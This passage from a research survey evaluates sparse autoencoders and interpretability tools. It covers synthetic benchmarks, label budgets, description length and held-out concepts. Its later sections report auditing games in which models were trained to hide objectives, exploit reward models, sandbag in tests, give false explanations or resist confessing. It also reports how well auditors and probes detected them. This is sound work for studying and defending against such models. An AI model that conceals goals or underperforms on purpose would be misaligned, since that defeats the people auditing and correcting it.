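| TPP | 10, 100, 500 | −0.03, 0.46, 0.60 | −0.69, −0.57, −0.49 |
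| SCR | 10, 100, 500 | 0.65, −0.15, −0.64 | 0.41, −0.34, −0.42 |

Sparse probing does best. Its correlation with MCC is always positive, and it is close to zero (0.01, 0.23 and 0.19) for rare single features, as it should be, since a dictionary of this size isn't expected to contain them. But the test is too easy to separate good dictionaries from better ones. With 16 latents, almost every trained autoencoder detected single features with more than 99 per cent accuracy, although their MCCs ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

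TPP has no relation to MCC at its usual setting of 10 latents. With more latents the relation becomes positive, but it is even stronger for features that the dictionary isn't expected to contain (0.75 with 100 latents), so TPP is probably measuring something else. SCR looks reasonable with 10 latents, but with 500, better dictionaries tend to score worse. Even with 10, a perfect dictionary built from the planted features ranked below 11 of the 35 trained ones.

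A test can therefore have correct labels and still reward the wrong dictionary. Every label in this experiment came straight from the generator, so labelling errors can't explain the failures of TPP and SCR. How a test uses the labels matters, and the results of these two tests depend heavily on how many latents they switch off. Chanin couldn't check interpretability scores or RAVEL this way, because interpretability scores need features that people can describe in words and RAVEL needs a real language model to edit.

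### How much planted features resemble real ones

When features are planted, the generator determines the right units, so nobody has to decide between "Mary" and "Mary or John". A dictionary can then be graded on whether it recovers those units. This certainty extends to real models only if their activations resemble the generator's.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso point out that their synthetic data reproduce several patterns found in language models, including Matryoshka's good benchmark scores despite poor reconstructions and the advantage of labelled probes. This is some evidence that the data resemble real models, but a generator can reproduce known patterns for the wrong reasons. They acknowledge that nobody knows how many features a real model has, how strongly these are correlated or what else the generator leaves out.

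Chanin and Garriga-Alonso describe SynthSAEBench as a lower bound, meaning that a design that fails when every feature is a direction is unlikely to work on a real model. Korznikov and colleagues argue similarly that adding realistic correlations to their own experiment would be unlikely to improve the results. That is plausible, but their experiment is also harder than a real model in one respect. It places 3,200 random directions in only 100 dimensions, so each feature's nearest neighbour has a cosine similarity of about 0.36. The figure is about 0.15 in SynthSAEBench, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimate that a billion features would produce the same similarity in a model the size of Gemma-2-2B. This crowding may explain some of the failures in 100 dimensions.

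Success on synthetic data transfers even less reliably to real models. TopK recovered nearly every feature in the easiest synthetic setting, but on Gemma-2-2B its restricted versions were as competitive with the ordinary version as other designs' restricted versions were with theirs. Korznikov and colleagues concluded that TopK's advantage came from the simplified data. The assessment of a benchmark can also depend on how the synthetic data is generated. When Chanin changed how often features occur and how much their strengths vary, the correlation between SCR and MCC at the usual setting ranged from 0.90 to −0.10, though each of these variants had only five trained autoencoders.

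A failure that persists across several generators is therefore better evidence about a method than a high score on one of them. Matching Pursuit, for example, still reconstructed activations well but recovered features poorly when the team changed the correlations, the firing rates and the depth of the trees. But all of these variants build activations by adding separate directions. A dictionary could recover every planted feature and still have no good way to represent the days of the week, which some language models arrange in a circle.

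## Counting labels: performance as a function of the label budget

The linear probes that outperformed every autoencoder on planted features had an advantage besides their design, because Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained them on two million labelled activations. On AxBench, the difference in means used 144 labelled texts per concept. Each comparison covers only one number of labels, and a method that wins with 144 might lose with eight. A label-budget curve plots a method's test score against $n$, the total number of labels used for training, selection and tuning. This total excludes test labels because the method doesn't learn from them.

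Here are some invented accuracies for detecting texts about dogs. We start with the latent whose description fits dogs best, then use any labels we have to set its threshold or to switch to a better latent.

| Labels used | 0 | 8 | 64 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.88 | 0.95 |
| Dictionary latent | 0.72 | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.89 |

Without labels, the probe can only guess, while the latent scores 0.72 from the dictionary and its descriptions alone. From 8 to 64 labels, the probe gains 0.06 each time the number of labels doubles, and the latent gains about 0.01. Their scores are equal at 64 labels. After that, the probe keeps improving, but the latent approaches a ceiling near 0.89 because labels can't improve on the best latent in the dictionary.

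We can also compare the two methods by how many labels the probe needs to match the latent's score. The probe reaches 0.72, the latent's score with no labels, at $8 \times 2^{1/3}$, or about 10, labels. It needs about 40 to match the latent's score with 8 labels. *How Many Data Points is a Prompt Worth?* (2021) made this kind of comparison between fine-tuning with and without a written prompt, averaging the difference in the number of labels over the accuracies that both methods reached. On almost every task, the prompt was worth hundreds of labelled examples.

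A high score with zero labels is better evidence about a dictionary than a high score with 144, since no labels for the concept helped produce it. The evidence is still limited, because a chatbot asked whether a text is about dogs would also do well without labels.

### 113 tasks at twenty budgets

Kantamneni and colleagues came closest to measuring such curves. Their 113 tasks include telling whether a headline ran on the front page, whether a text contains the phrase "living room" and whether an athlete plays basketball. They expected autoencoders to do slightly worse when labels were plentiful, but hoped that when labels were few, latents that already corresponded to concepts would give a classifier a head start.

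For each task, they took Gemma-2-9B's activation at layer 20 on the last token of each text. They ranked latents by how much their average activity differed between positive and negative training examples, kept the top 16 or 128, and fitted a logistic regression on them. They also tried five kinds of classifier on the raw activations, ranging from logistic regression to small neural networks, with ten settings for each.

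Someone who has both kinds of method still has to decide which to use on a given task. The team therefore used a rule they call the "quiver of arrows", where the arrows are the methods a practitioner has available. From any set of methods $M$, the rule picks the one with the best validation score $V$:

$$p^*(M) = \arg\max_{p \in M} V(p)$$

If $B$ is the set of ordinary classifiers, $S$ the set of classifiers on latents and $T$ the test score, the benefit of having an autoencoder is

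$$\Delta = T\big(p^*(B \cup S)\big) - T\big(p^*(B)\big)$$

Both scores are AUROCs. Suppose the best ordinary classifier scores 0.90 in validation and 0.89 on the test, while a classifier on latents scores 0.92 and 0.86. The rule picks the latents, and $\Delta$ is −0.03.

Picking methods by test score instead would have produced some wins by luck. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, the paper's two lead authors report that the autoencoders seemed to win on some very noisy datasets, but that the advantage disappeared once they chose methods by validation score.

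The team applied the rule at 20 training sizes from 2 to 1,024 examples. Adding autoencoders gave no average gain at any size. They also didn't help with unbalanced data, where the share of positive examples ranged from 5 to 95 per cent.

The rule doesn't work if the validation data are misleading, so for two other conditions the team compared logistic regression directly with a single classifier on latents. Logistic regression did better on average when they flipped up to half of the training labels, and on eight tasks where the test texts differed in kind from the training texts. In one of those tasks, they translated the "living room" texts into French. One latent had detected the English phrase almost perfectly, but its AUROC fell to 0.64 because it wasn't active on the French phrase at all.

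A single latent had an advantage on a grammar dataset with many wrong labels. The majority vote of three language models differed from about a quarter of the labels. On those sentences, the single latent matched the majority vote more often than a classifier on 128 latents did, and much more often than logistic regression on activations. Overall, the three methods were about equally accurate. The fitted classifiers had probably learned some of the labelling errors, which a single latent can hardly do.

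The strength of the baselines also mattered. When the team used each latent's highest activation anywhere in the text instead of its activation on the last token, the share of tasks that latents won rose from 2.2 to 19.6 per cent, but the baselines still used only the last token. After the team added a baseline that learns which tokens to attend to, the latents' share fell to 8.7 per cent.

### Untested ways to save labels

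If a dictionary reduced the number of labels needed, as in the invented example, the gain should have been largest with four or eight labelled examples. No such gain appeared on average, which is strong evidence against the idea that a classifier on many latents needs fewer labels.

A dictionary could still reduce the number of labels needed in ways the team didn't test. Their smallest budget was two labels, and they always used labels to choose the latents, so they had no score for a latent chosen by its description. In the experiments with few labels, they always used at least 16 latents. The earlier calculation, in which 24 labels were enough to find a perfect dog detector among 16,384 latents, applies only to choosing a single latent.

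Validation scores also carry little information when there are very few labels. Most methods had perfect validation scores at the smallest sizes, and the team broke ties in favour of the latents. The comparison at those sizes was therefore mostly between default choices, though the latents still gained nothing from the tie-breaking.

The team counts labels more strictly than most do, because the $n$ examples include those used for validation, either through cross-validation or by setting aside a fifth of them. However, they chose the dictionary type and the number of latents partly from test scores. They acknowledge this as a slight leak, though they made these choices only once for all the tasks.

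They also used layer 20 for every task because the baselines did best there. A reader of the lead authors' post objected that even a perfect dictionary might lose under this rule. If the model represents a concept clearly only at another layer, an ordinary classifier can still combine many weakly related directions at layer 20, but 16 latents may not be enough. Someone replied that this was possible in principle but doubted that it would make a big difference. Choosing the layer separately for each method, by validation score, would settle the question.

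### Later tests

Kantamneni and colleagues repeated the tests with few, unbalanced and noisy labels on Llama-3.1-8B and again found no improvement. They also compared eight autoencoder designs published between October 2023 and December 2024. Newer designs did slightly better, but the trend was not statistically significant.

Studies of newer autoencoders have mostly tested them with plentiful labels. *Shaped SAEs* (2026) uses the 113 tasks only in the standard setting, with enough balanced data. It also uses SAEBench's probing test, which provides 4,000 training examples per task. On that kind of test, Korznikov and colleagues' autoencoders with frozen parts scored within 3 to 8 per cent of ordinary ones, using probes limited to five latents.

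*Beyond Token Scale* (2026) does vary the budget, from 1 to 256 labelled documents per class, and gives every method the same documents. It summarises each curve by its average accuracy $A$ over the doublings:

$$\frac{1}{\log_2 n_{\max} - \log_2 n_{\min}} \int A \; d(\log_2 n)$$

In the invented example, this average from 8 to 1,024 labels is 0.87 for the latent and 0.86 for the probe. From 64 labels onwards it is 0.89 for the latent and 0.92 for the probe, so which method scores higher depends on the range. The average can't include the score at zero labels, because zero has no logarithm. The paper measures differences from another autoencoder design. This comparison helps to show which dictionary saves more labels, but not whether a dictionary saves any compared with raw activations.

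Detectors that learn from labelled examples without autoencoders have meanwhile improved. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) tested new probes on the same model and many of the same datasets. The best design beat Kantamneni and colleagues' logistic regression, which had a median AUROC of 0.944, by an average of 3.1 percentage points. A linear probe trained with the 2026 paper's own setup reached only 0.814. Both baselines are linear, so how researchers fit a baseline can matter more than the differences they want to measure.

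Some positive results for latents remain. Gallifant and colleagues reported in 2025 that classifiers on latents beat a baseline on safety-related datasets. Their classifiers used latents from the whole text, each converted to on or off, while the baseline used only the last token. The survey *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) argues that the positive and negative results need not conflict, because the studies differ in their inputs, classifiers and baselines. Kantamneni and colleagues also tried converting latents to on or off, and got worse results. So the finding for small budgets still stands, but few later studies have tested it.

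### Description length

A single number that rewards learning from few labels would make methods easier to compare. Elena Voita and Ivan Titov proposed one in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*. Suppose Alice and Bob both have the activations but only Alice has the labels, and she wants to send them to Bob in as few bits as possible. She sends a first block without compression. Both then train the same probe on the labels sent so far, and Alice uses its predictions to compress the next block. They repeat this until Bob has every label. If there are $K$ possible labels and the blocks end at $t_1 < t_2 < \dots < t_S = n$, the total length in bits is

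$$L = t_1 \log_2 K \; - \sum_{i=1}^{S-1} \; \sum_{j=t_i+1}^{t_{i+1}} \log_2 p_i(y_j \mid x_j)$$

where $p_i$ is the probability from the probe trained on the first $t_i$ labels. A probe that learns quickly gives a short code, and the total is essentially the area under a curve of loss against $n$.

Suppose a dog detector is right 70 per cent of the time and always gives its answer a probability of 0.70. A correct answer costs $-\log_2 0.70 = 0.51$ bits and a wrong one $-\log_2 0.30 = 1.74$, for an average of 0.88. Doing the same for the other accuracies, and retraining after 8 and 64 labels, we get these lengths for the invented example:

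| Labels sent | Probe (bits) | Latent (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| First 8 | 8.0 | 6.8 |
| Next 56 | 49.4 | 35.5 |
| Next 960 | 508.2 | 508.2 |
| **All 1,024** | **565.5** | **550.6** |

(The standard code would also charge the latent 8 bits for the first block, giving it no credit for its description.)

Voita and Titov applied this measure to Hewitt and Liang's random tags. On ELMo's lowest layer, a neural network probe was more accurate on the random tags (96.3 per cent) than on real parts of speech (93.7). But the description length was 302,000 bits for the random tags and 173,000 for the real ones, because the probe needed many more examples to learn the random tags. Across ten probe designs, accuracy was higher on the random tags in eight, but the real tags had the shorter description length in all ten.

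The measure also helps estimate how much a method learned from its labels. After training on all 1,024 labels, the invented probe could encode them in about 293 bits. The difference of 272 bits is roughly how much it had to learn. For the latent, the difference is only 39 bits. Retraining more often would lower both differences. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) develops this quantity to distinguish training that brings out an ability a model already has from training that teaches a new one. A small value makes it less likely that a detector learned the task by itself, but it can also mean that the method couldn't use more labels, as with the latent here.

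Description length still depends on how many labels we count. The invented latent is ahead by 15 bits after 1,024 labels, but the probe then uses 0.21 fewer bits than the latent on each further label and overtakes it after about 70 more. Whitney, Song and colleagues found real reversals of this kind in *Evaluating representations by the complexity of learning low-loss predictors* (2020). They trained classifiers to recognise handwritten digits from three kinds of input. Features from an autoencoder gave the lowest loss of the three with 60 labelled images and the highest with 31,936.

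Whitney and colleagues recommend fixing the target instead of the budget. If $L(n)$ is the expected loss on new examples after $n$ labels and $\varepsilon$ is a loss we would accept, the sample complexity is the number of labels needed to reach it,

$$N(\varepsilon) = \min\{n : L(n) \le \varepsilon\}$$

and the surplus description length adds up the excess loss along the way:

$$\mathrm{SDL}(\varepsilon) = \sum_{i=1}^{\infty} \max\big(0,\ L(i) - \varepsilon\big)$$

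To reach a loss of 0.1 on the digits, features from a network trained on other images needed 3,395 labels, raw pixels needed 31,936, and the autoencoder's features needed even more. With only 60 labels, the measures give a lower bound for each method, which avoids ranking the methods too early.

Sample complexity can also be defined by a target accuracy. In the invented example, the latent needs about 5 labels to reach 0.80 and the probe needs 25. The probe reaches 0.95 with 1,024 labels, when the latent is still well below that accuracy. Which method wins therefore depends on the target, but researchers at least have to state what they count as success.

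### What counts as a label

All of these measures assume that we know which labels to count. AxBench's examples cost less than $0.00006 each because GPT-4o-mini wrote them, and Wu and colleagues estimate that training ReFT-r1 on 144 of them costs about $0.008 per concept. At that price, using 32 fewer labels saves about $0.002, so a practitioner has little reason to count them. But if we want to know what a win shows about the model, these labels should count in full, however little they cost, because they add information about the concept from outside the model.

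Wu and colleagues also trained ReFT-r1 on 6 to 144 examples for each of ten concepts. Its scores mostly rose at first and then levelled off, though the trend for detection in the larger model was less clear. These totals include only training examples. If the team tuned the steering strength as in the main experiment, a judge also rated 70 answers per concept, many more than the six examples in the smallest training set.

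Labels also differ in value. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, trained probes to detect spam and dishonest answers from very few positive examples. With 1 to 10 positive examples of spam, using 1,750 negatives raised the AUROC of the best probes by an average of 0.045 compared with using equal numbers of positives and negatives. With 50 to 150 positives, the extra negatives made no difference. A label-budget curve would count ten positives and 1,750 negatives as 1,760 labels, even though negative examples of dishonesty are very easy to collect if nearly everything a model writes is honest. Papers should therefore report the numbers of positive and negative labels separately.

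Doubling the number of positive examples with text generated by GPT-4o-mini improved the probes about as much as doubling the number of real ones. Using generated text to multiply the positive examples by ten or twenty made the probes worse on average, apparently because the probes learned the style of that text. Tyagi and Heimersheim fixed their main probes' settings in advance, so those probes needed no labels for tuning. They did tune the settings for an additional test, but did not count the labels they used for this.

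A written description of a concept also carries information. *Rules of Thumb for Decision Models* (2026) compares a language model given labelled examples in its prompt with a classifier trained on the same pool of examples. The classifier trailed by 7.5 to 7.9 percentage points with 5 examples per class and by about 2.5 with 100. The language model probably already had much of the information that the classifier got from the additional labels.

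How we count labels affects how we read AxBench, where the labelled and unlabelled methods start from the same written descriptions. At Paulo and colleagues' price, describing a latent costs about a fortieth as much as writing 144 examples. If we count only what a person has to supply, the two kinds of method have the same budget, and the difference in means easily wins at detection. If we count examples, the labelled method uses 144 and the unlabelled one uses none. Counting what a person supplies is right for choosing a tool, but counting examples is better for judging whether the dictionary already separated the concept.

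Counting labels leaves out the compute needed to train a dictionary. Suppose a dictionary costs $10,000 to train and saves 32 labels per concept. If people provide the labels for $1 each, the savings cover the training cost after about 310 concepts. At AxBench's price per label, that would take more than five million concepts. Someone who downloads a published dictionary avoids the training cost, but a comparison of research programmes should include it.

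When labels are nearly free, performance with few labels matters mainly for concepts that no labeller can recognise. Tyagi and Heimersheim give the example of a highly capable misaligned system. Only that system could produce new examples of its misalignment, and nobody could easily check them.

Nobody could draw the curve for such a concept either, because every point requires labelled test examples. Kantamneni and colleagues used an average of 1,945 test examples per task, even to score classifiers trained on only two examples. Researchers therefore have to use stand-in concepts whose labels come from records or from the way the researchers built the data. One good stand-in is whether a headline ran on the front page, because the newspaper's archive records this but a person or a language model reading the headline could often only guess.

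## Withholding the concept or the setting until the method is frozen

A stand-in concept is of little use if a method's builders have already tuned the method on it. To avoid this, researchers can withhold examples, the setting the examples come from, or the concept itself until they have finished designing and tuning the method. Each choice tests a different claim.

| Kept back | In the case of dogs | Claim that a good score supports |
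|---|---|---|
| Examples | New posts from the forum that supplied the training texts | The detector has learned more than its own training texts |
| Setting | Vets' reports, or posts in French | The detector follows something that texts about dogs share, not a habit of one forum |
| Concept | Apple trees, after the builders tuned everything on dogs | The method works for concepts its builders didn't have in mind |

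Held-out examples and settings test a single detector, while a held-out concept tests the whole method for making detectors. But a method can pass that test without any understanding of the model. Given 144 labelled texts about apple trees, a difference in means will produce an apple-tree detector as easily as it produced one for dogs. A held-out concept is therefore the best test of a dictionary when it comes with few or no labels, because the direction then has to come from the dictionary.

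### A protocol for held-out concepts

Existing tests meet this standard only in part. AxBench took its concepts from the descriptions of existing latents, and Jørgensen and Hansen's untouched layer and forums tested their recipe on topics that still came with their own tags. A stricter test could work like this:

1. The builders freeze the dictionary, the latents' descriptions, the rule for choosing a latent and every setting, and give a copy to a third party.
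2. The third party, who hasn't examined the dictionary, chooses the concepts and collects labelled test texts from several settings.
3. For each concept, the third party reveals a written description and a fixed allowance of labelled examples, such as 0, 8 or 64. Labels for choosing a latent or tuning a threshold come out of this allowance.
4. The frozen method scores every test text once. The third party keeps the test labels.
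5. The baselines get the same description and the same allowance. Without labels, the main baseline is a prompt containing the description. With labels, the baselines include a difference in means, a classifier on word counts, and a random dictionary with the same rule for choosing latents.
6. The third party publishes the results for every concept and doesn't use those concepts again.

The third step has a loophole. A language model can turn a description into 144 labelled texts, as GPT-4o-mini did for AxBench, so a method with an allowance of zero labelled examples could still train on generated ones. The third party could ban this, or allow it for every method and report those results separately.

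The test also needs many concepts, because extra test texts can't make up for having too few. Suppose a method is no better than the baseline, so it has an even chance of winning on each concept. It will win on at least 70 per cent of the concepts about 17 per cent of the time if there are 10 concepts, but only about 0.3 per cent of the time if there are 50.

### Harmful intent in unfamiliar forms

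A March 2025 Google DeepMind study of harmful requests held out settings. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues expected a probe on a few latents to generalise better than a dense probe, an ordinary linear probe that can use every entry of the activation. If latents correspond to the model's own concepts, a probe restricted to a few of them should be less able to pick up accidental differences between the harmful and harmless training prompts.

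The team used 4,046 prompts for training, 1,014 for validation and 3,850 from other sources as a shifted test set. To make the task harder, they added jailbreaks to some harmful prompts. They also made some harmful-looking prompts innocent, for example by asking only how many words a text contains. Four jailbreaks and two of these innocent tasks appeared in training. The shifted set used two other jailbreaks and two other innocent tasks, such as repeating a text in capitals.

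The dense probe, trained on layer 20 of the chat version of Gemma-2-9B, had an AUROC of 1.0 on the training and validation prompts and about 0.999 on the shifted set. No single autoencoder latent could fit even the training prompts. Probes with around 20 latents fit them and were nearly perfect on new prompts of the same kind, but did clearly worse on the shifted set. The team suspected that their autoencoders had been trained on too little chat data. Further training on chat conversations closed only about half the gap to the dense probe.

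The team also trained dense probes on the autoencoders' reconstructions instead of the activations themselves. With the original autoencoders, this lowered performance by only 0.002 on new prompts of the same kind but by 0.048 on the shifted set. So the autoencoders had discarded information about harmful intent, and testing only on new prompts of the same kind would hardly have revealed the loss.

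The latents helped the team check the data. One of the latents that best separated the two groups responded to question marks, which led the team to notice that only the harmless prompts included questions. They then removed such differences, which probably helped the dense probe too, since it might otherwise have relied on them. The comparison may therefore understate what the latents contributed. However, Kantamneni and colleagues found similar flaws by reading the texts that most activated a linear probe.

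### Whether a perfect dictionary would have won

After this study, the team deprioritized fundamental research on sparse autoencoders, at least for a time, but kept autoencoders as a tool. Smith and colleagues also gave other reasons, including other groups' negative results on detection, steering and unlearning. They argued that if autoencoders were a big step forward, finding tasks where they beat baselines should not be so hard.

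Marks objected that the experiment tested whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on only a few sensible concepts, not how well autoencoders decompose activations. He wrote that even with a perfect decomposition, probes on a few latents might not generalise much better than dense probes.

Suppose a dictionary has one perfect latent for harmful intent and another for questions, and every harmless training prompt is a question while no harmful one is. A probe limited to one latent could choose either, because both separate the training prompts perfectly. If it chooses the question latent, it will misclassify harmless instructions as harmful, even though the dictionary contains the right latent. Someone who reads the latents could rule out the question latent, and Marks considers this use of human understanding a fair test of interpretability.

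Neel Nanda, one of the study's authors, answered that the probing result was only one of several reasons he changed his mind. He still thought it counted against autoencoders, because they should help with concepts people care about, such as harmful intent. He would have accepted slightly worse performance than the dense probe's, but he took the size of the gap to mean that the autoencoders had failed to find the right concepts, either because they were poor or because harmful intent isn't a true concept in the model.

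Marks seems right about the probes on a few latents, and the team itself had become unsure whether even an ideal autoencoder should win this comparison. But the loss of 0.048 from using reconstructions shows a flaw in these autoencoders whether or not sparse probes are a good test, because a perfect decomposition would have discarded nothing.

### Auditing games

Everyone in that study knew that the concept was harmful intent. In an auditing game, by contrast, one team trains a hidden behaviour into a model, and other people have to discover it without being told what it is. Evan Hubinger proposed such a game in *Automating Auditing*, and Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran an influential one in 2025. Their model had learned to exploit a reward model, a system that scores a chatbot's answers during training, and to conceal this.

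*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams discovered the hidden objective. Sparse autoencoders were among the teams' tools, and *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) reports that inspecting active latents led teams to the answer. But Marks later wrote that semantic search, which finds texts by meaning rather than exact wording, was a good baseline in the game. He concluded that understanding the training data without interpretability was easier than his team had realised. The teams' success therefore shows that latents can lead people to a concept nobody has told them about, but it doesn't show that the task required latents.

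People can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (Bricken, Wang and colleagues, 2025) replaced them with a language-model agent that could chat with the model, analyse data and use interpretability tools. The agent solved the same game in only 13 per cent of attempts, partly because it tended to fix on an early guess. Running many agents in parallel and pooling their findings raised the success rate to 42 per cent.

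A later tool can work without the training data. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one language model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from that description. This training rewarded accurate reconstruction and used no concept labels, although both models were first trained on summaries of text written by Claude. Agents with this tool outperformed baselines on the same misaligned model. Some succeeded without access to that model's training data, so semantic search cannot explain their success. But Marks worked on both projects, so the hidden objective was not withheld from the tool's builders.

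The UK AI Security Institute and partners ran a harder game, described in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025). They gave investigators five models, two of which had learned to hide some of their abilities in tests. The other three were harmless, but the opposing team had given them odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, to cause false alarms. In 160 person-hours without training the models, the investigators flagged all three harmless models and missed one of the two that hid abilities. They were right about one of the five models, where coin flips would average two and a half. After another 80 hours, in which they could also train the models, they were right about two.

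Linear probes for deception correctly flagged one of the two real cases on many tasks, but the odd habits also triggered them. After the game, when everyone knew the answers, the team tried more methods, and sparse autoencoders looked promising. Taylor and colleagues warn that this isn't strong evidence the investigators could have won with sparse autoencoders. Anyone who knows which models are hiding something can keep adjusting a method until it picks them out, which is why the protocol freezes methods before the concepts are revealed.

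### Comparing tools across many planted behaviours

A single game is too small to rank tools, so later studies use many models. They also compare interpretability with methods that only send text to the model and read its replies.

A model has to represent a secret internally to act on it, so the secret might be detectable in its activations even if the model conceals it in its answers. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (Cywiński, Ryd et al., 2025) tested this on models with three kinds of secret: a word, an encoded instruction and the user's gender. Sparse autoencoders helped a language-model auditor guess the secrets more often, but the best text-only methods did better in all three settings. The auditor also knew what kind of secret to look for. For gender, only the value was withheld, and the auditor had just two options to choose from.

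AuditBench is less conclusive on this question. Sheshadri and colleagues trained versions of Llama 3.3 70B to each show one of 14 behaviours, such as flattering the user or growing defensive about the dignity of inanimate objects. They combined two ways of instilling each behaviour with two kinds of training against confessing it, which gave 56 models. An agent questioned each model, with or without one extra tool, and then listed ten guesses about its behaviour. A run succeeded if any guess was right.

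With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5 per cent of runs. The best three tools had a helper model write many varied prompts, and raised this to between 51.6 and 58.0 per cent. The effect of the five interpretability tools, which included sparse autoencoders, depended on how the team had trained the models:

| How the behaviour was planted | Milder training against confessing | Stronger training against confessing |
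|---|---|---|
| Documents describing the behaviour | Success up from 40.2 to 46.9% | Down by 3.5 points |
| Example conversations | Hardly any change | Down by 3.8 points |

These figures depend on the agent's skill as well as the tools. On models that cheat at programming by writing code to fit the test cases, the autoencoder found latents for the input and output formats of programming problems, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and missed the behaviour. Without a helper model, the text-only techniques that did best with one were no better than ordinary chat, so presenting latents better might help too.

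In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) come closer to the protocol for held-out concepts because they fix the label budget. They trained 720 copies of Gemma-2-2B to answer yes or no according to randomly drawn rules. A rule for buying cars, for example, might depend on the car's colour and year but ignore its other eight properties. An agent saw ten of a model's decisions and had to predict the model's other decisions. Sometimes it also saw the output of one interpretability tool for the same ten cases.

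The team also varied whether a model had learned to explain its rule truthfully, give a false explanation or give none. These are the average accuracies in per cent.

| Information given to the agent | No explanation trained | Truthful explanation | False explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten decisions | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| Ten decisions and the model's own explanation | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| Ten decisions and gradient-based scores | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
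| Ten decisions and autoencoder latents | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |

The gradient-based scores estimate how strongly each property affects the answer. They helped even when the model's explanation was false, whereas the latents didn't help in any column. Zhong and colleagues also examined the scores directly. Gradients distinguished the rule's properties from the others fairly well (AUROC above 0.79), while the latents did no better than guessing. The latents mostly reflected which properties the text mentioned rather than which ones the model used. They also came from Gemma Scope, whose autoencoders had not been trained on these altered models.

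A program draws the rules, so the team can always get new ones without having to think of them. To test how far tuning carries over, the team had an AI research agent spend about 25 hours improving the best method using only the car-buying models. The agent's final version gained 2.0 points on car buying, 1.4 on other kinds of decision and 0.8 on models with false explanations. These gains are too small to be certain of, but the decline is what one would expect if part of an improvement is specific to the cases used for tuning.

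### Concepts that stop being secret

In *Towards Alignment Auditing as a Numbers-Go-Up Science* (2025), Marks proposed judging auditing tools by how much they improve an agent's performance on standard test models. This would make progress measurable, but once a set of test models is standard, researchers know which behaviours were planted in them. Researchers who keep trying new versions of a tool on the same models will find some that do well by luck, and agents built on newer language models may have been trained on descriptions of the planted behaviours.

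Tuning can affect results even within one study. Sheshadri and colleagues set aside 12 of their 56 models, covering six behaviours, for developing tools, but they included them in the final results. Their main example of an autoencoder helping comes from one of the 12, a model that expresses scepticism about AI regulation. The agent identified this behaviour in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone, 8 of 16 with the autoencoder, and 15 of 16 with the best text-only tools. The autoencoder's improvement over chat alone may be real, but a model that the team never used for tuning would have provided better evidence.

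A planted concept is also never fully unknown. Somebody had to think of it or write the program that generated it, so these tests can't include a concept that their designers couldn't imagine. Investigators usually know that there is something to find. AuditBench gives an agent ten guesses, which rewards listing common faults, but a real audit may involve a model with no hidden behaviour. The sandbagging game addressed this problem by including harmless models, and the investigators made most of their errors on those models.

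### Planted and natural behaviours

Planting a behaviour may leave traces that natural behaviours don't. Szablewski and colleagues tested this by planting the same three habits, including a preference for Italian food, in small models in several ways. They adjusted the training to make nearly all models with the same habit show it about equally often, so differences in how easily tools found the habit can't simply reflect its strength.

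Activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about activations, identified the habit 41.1 per cent of the time in models trained on it directly. When a second model learned the habit from the first model's answers, the rate fell to 16.3 per cent. Mixing the new data into the model's original preference training, which is closer to how an unwanted habit might arise, also tended to produce models that were hard to interpret. Sparse autoencoders gave so little usable signal that the team left them out of the main results.

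The quality of the planted model also matters, though not in a consistent direction. *How to train your model organism* (2026) planted biases in medical models and compared how much an interpretability tool revealed about those biases. Among models with a gender bias, the tool revealed less in those that had kept more of their original chat quality (a correlation of −0.40). Among models with a racial bias, it revealed more in those that were more accurate on their medical task (0.49). A tool's success on one planted model is therefore a poor guide to its success on another, even before considering natural behaviours.

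Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, studied behaviour that nobody had planted. They looked through a model's replies to real users' prompts for unexpected behaviour, then edited the prompts to find the cause. Gemma-3-27B, for example, misstated the range of numbers that a short program could return in 26 of 30 attempts. After the investigators renamed the program's "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", it made the mistake once in 30 attempts. The answer key came from rerunning the model on the edited prompts, so nobody had to know the cause in advance.

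The team then gave another language model the original conversation and a proposed edit, and asked it to predict whether the edit would change the behaviour. Sparse autoencoders, activation oracles and natural language autoencoders had helped in earlier auditing games. Here none of them improved the predictions for either of the two models tested, even after the team tried to find better prompts and settings.

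Karvonen and colleagues suggest that planted behaviours are easier because they show up as something out of place. For instance, if a model has a secret word, a tool may find that word in the activations for a text that never mentions it. The cause of a natural behaviour is usually in the prompt already, so finding it in the activations adds little. The tools often picked up both the cause and the behaviour, but hardly ever the connection between them. For edits that changed the behaviour, the natural language autoencoder's output included the connection in only 0.6 per cent of cases.

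This test checks whether a proposed cause is right, so it can't show whether a tool would have suggested that cause. The team looked at four published cases in which a natural language autoencoder had suggested the cause, and found that Claude Opus could guess each one from a description of the behaviour alone. Their method also covers only causes that someone can test by editing a prompt. Developers already use interpretability tools to judge whether a model privately suspects that it is being tested, but they have no known answers to check those judgements against.
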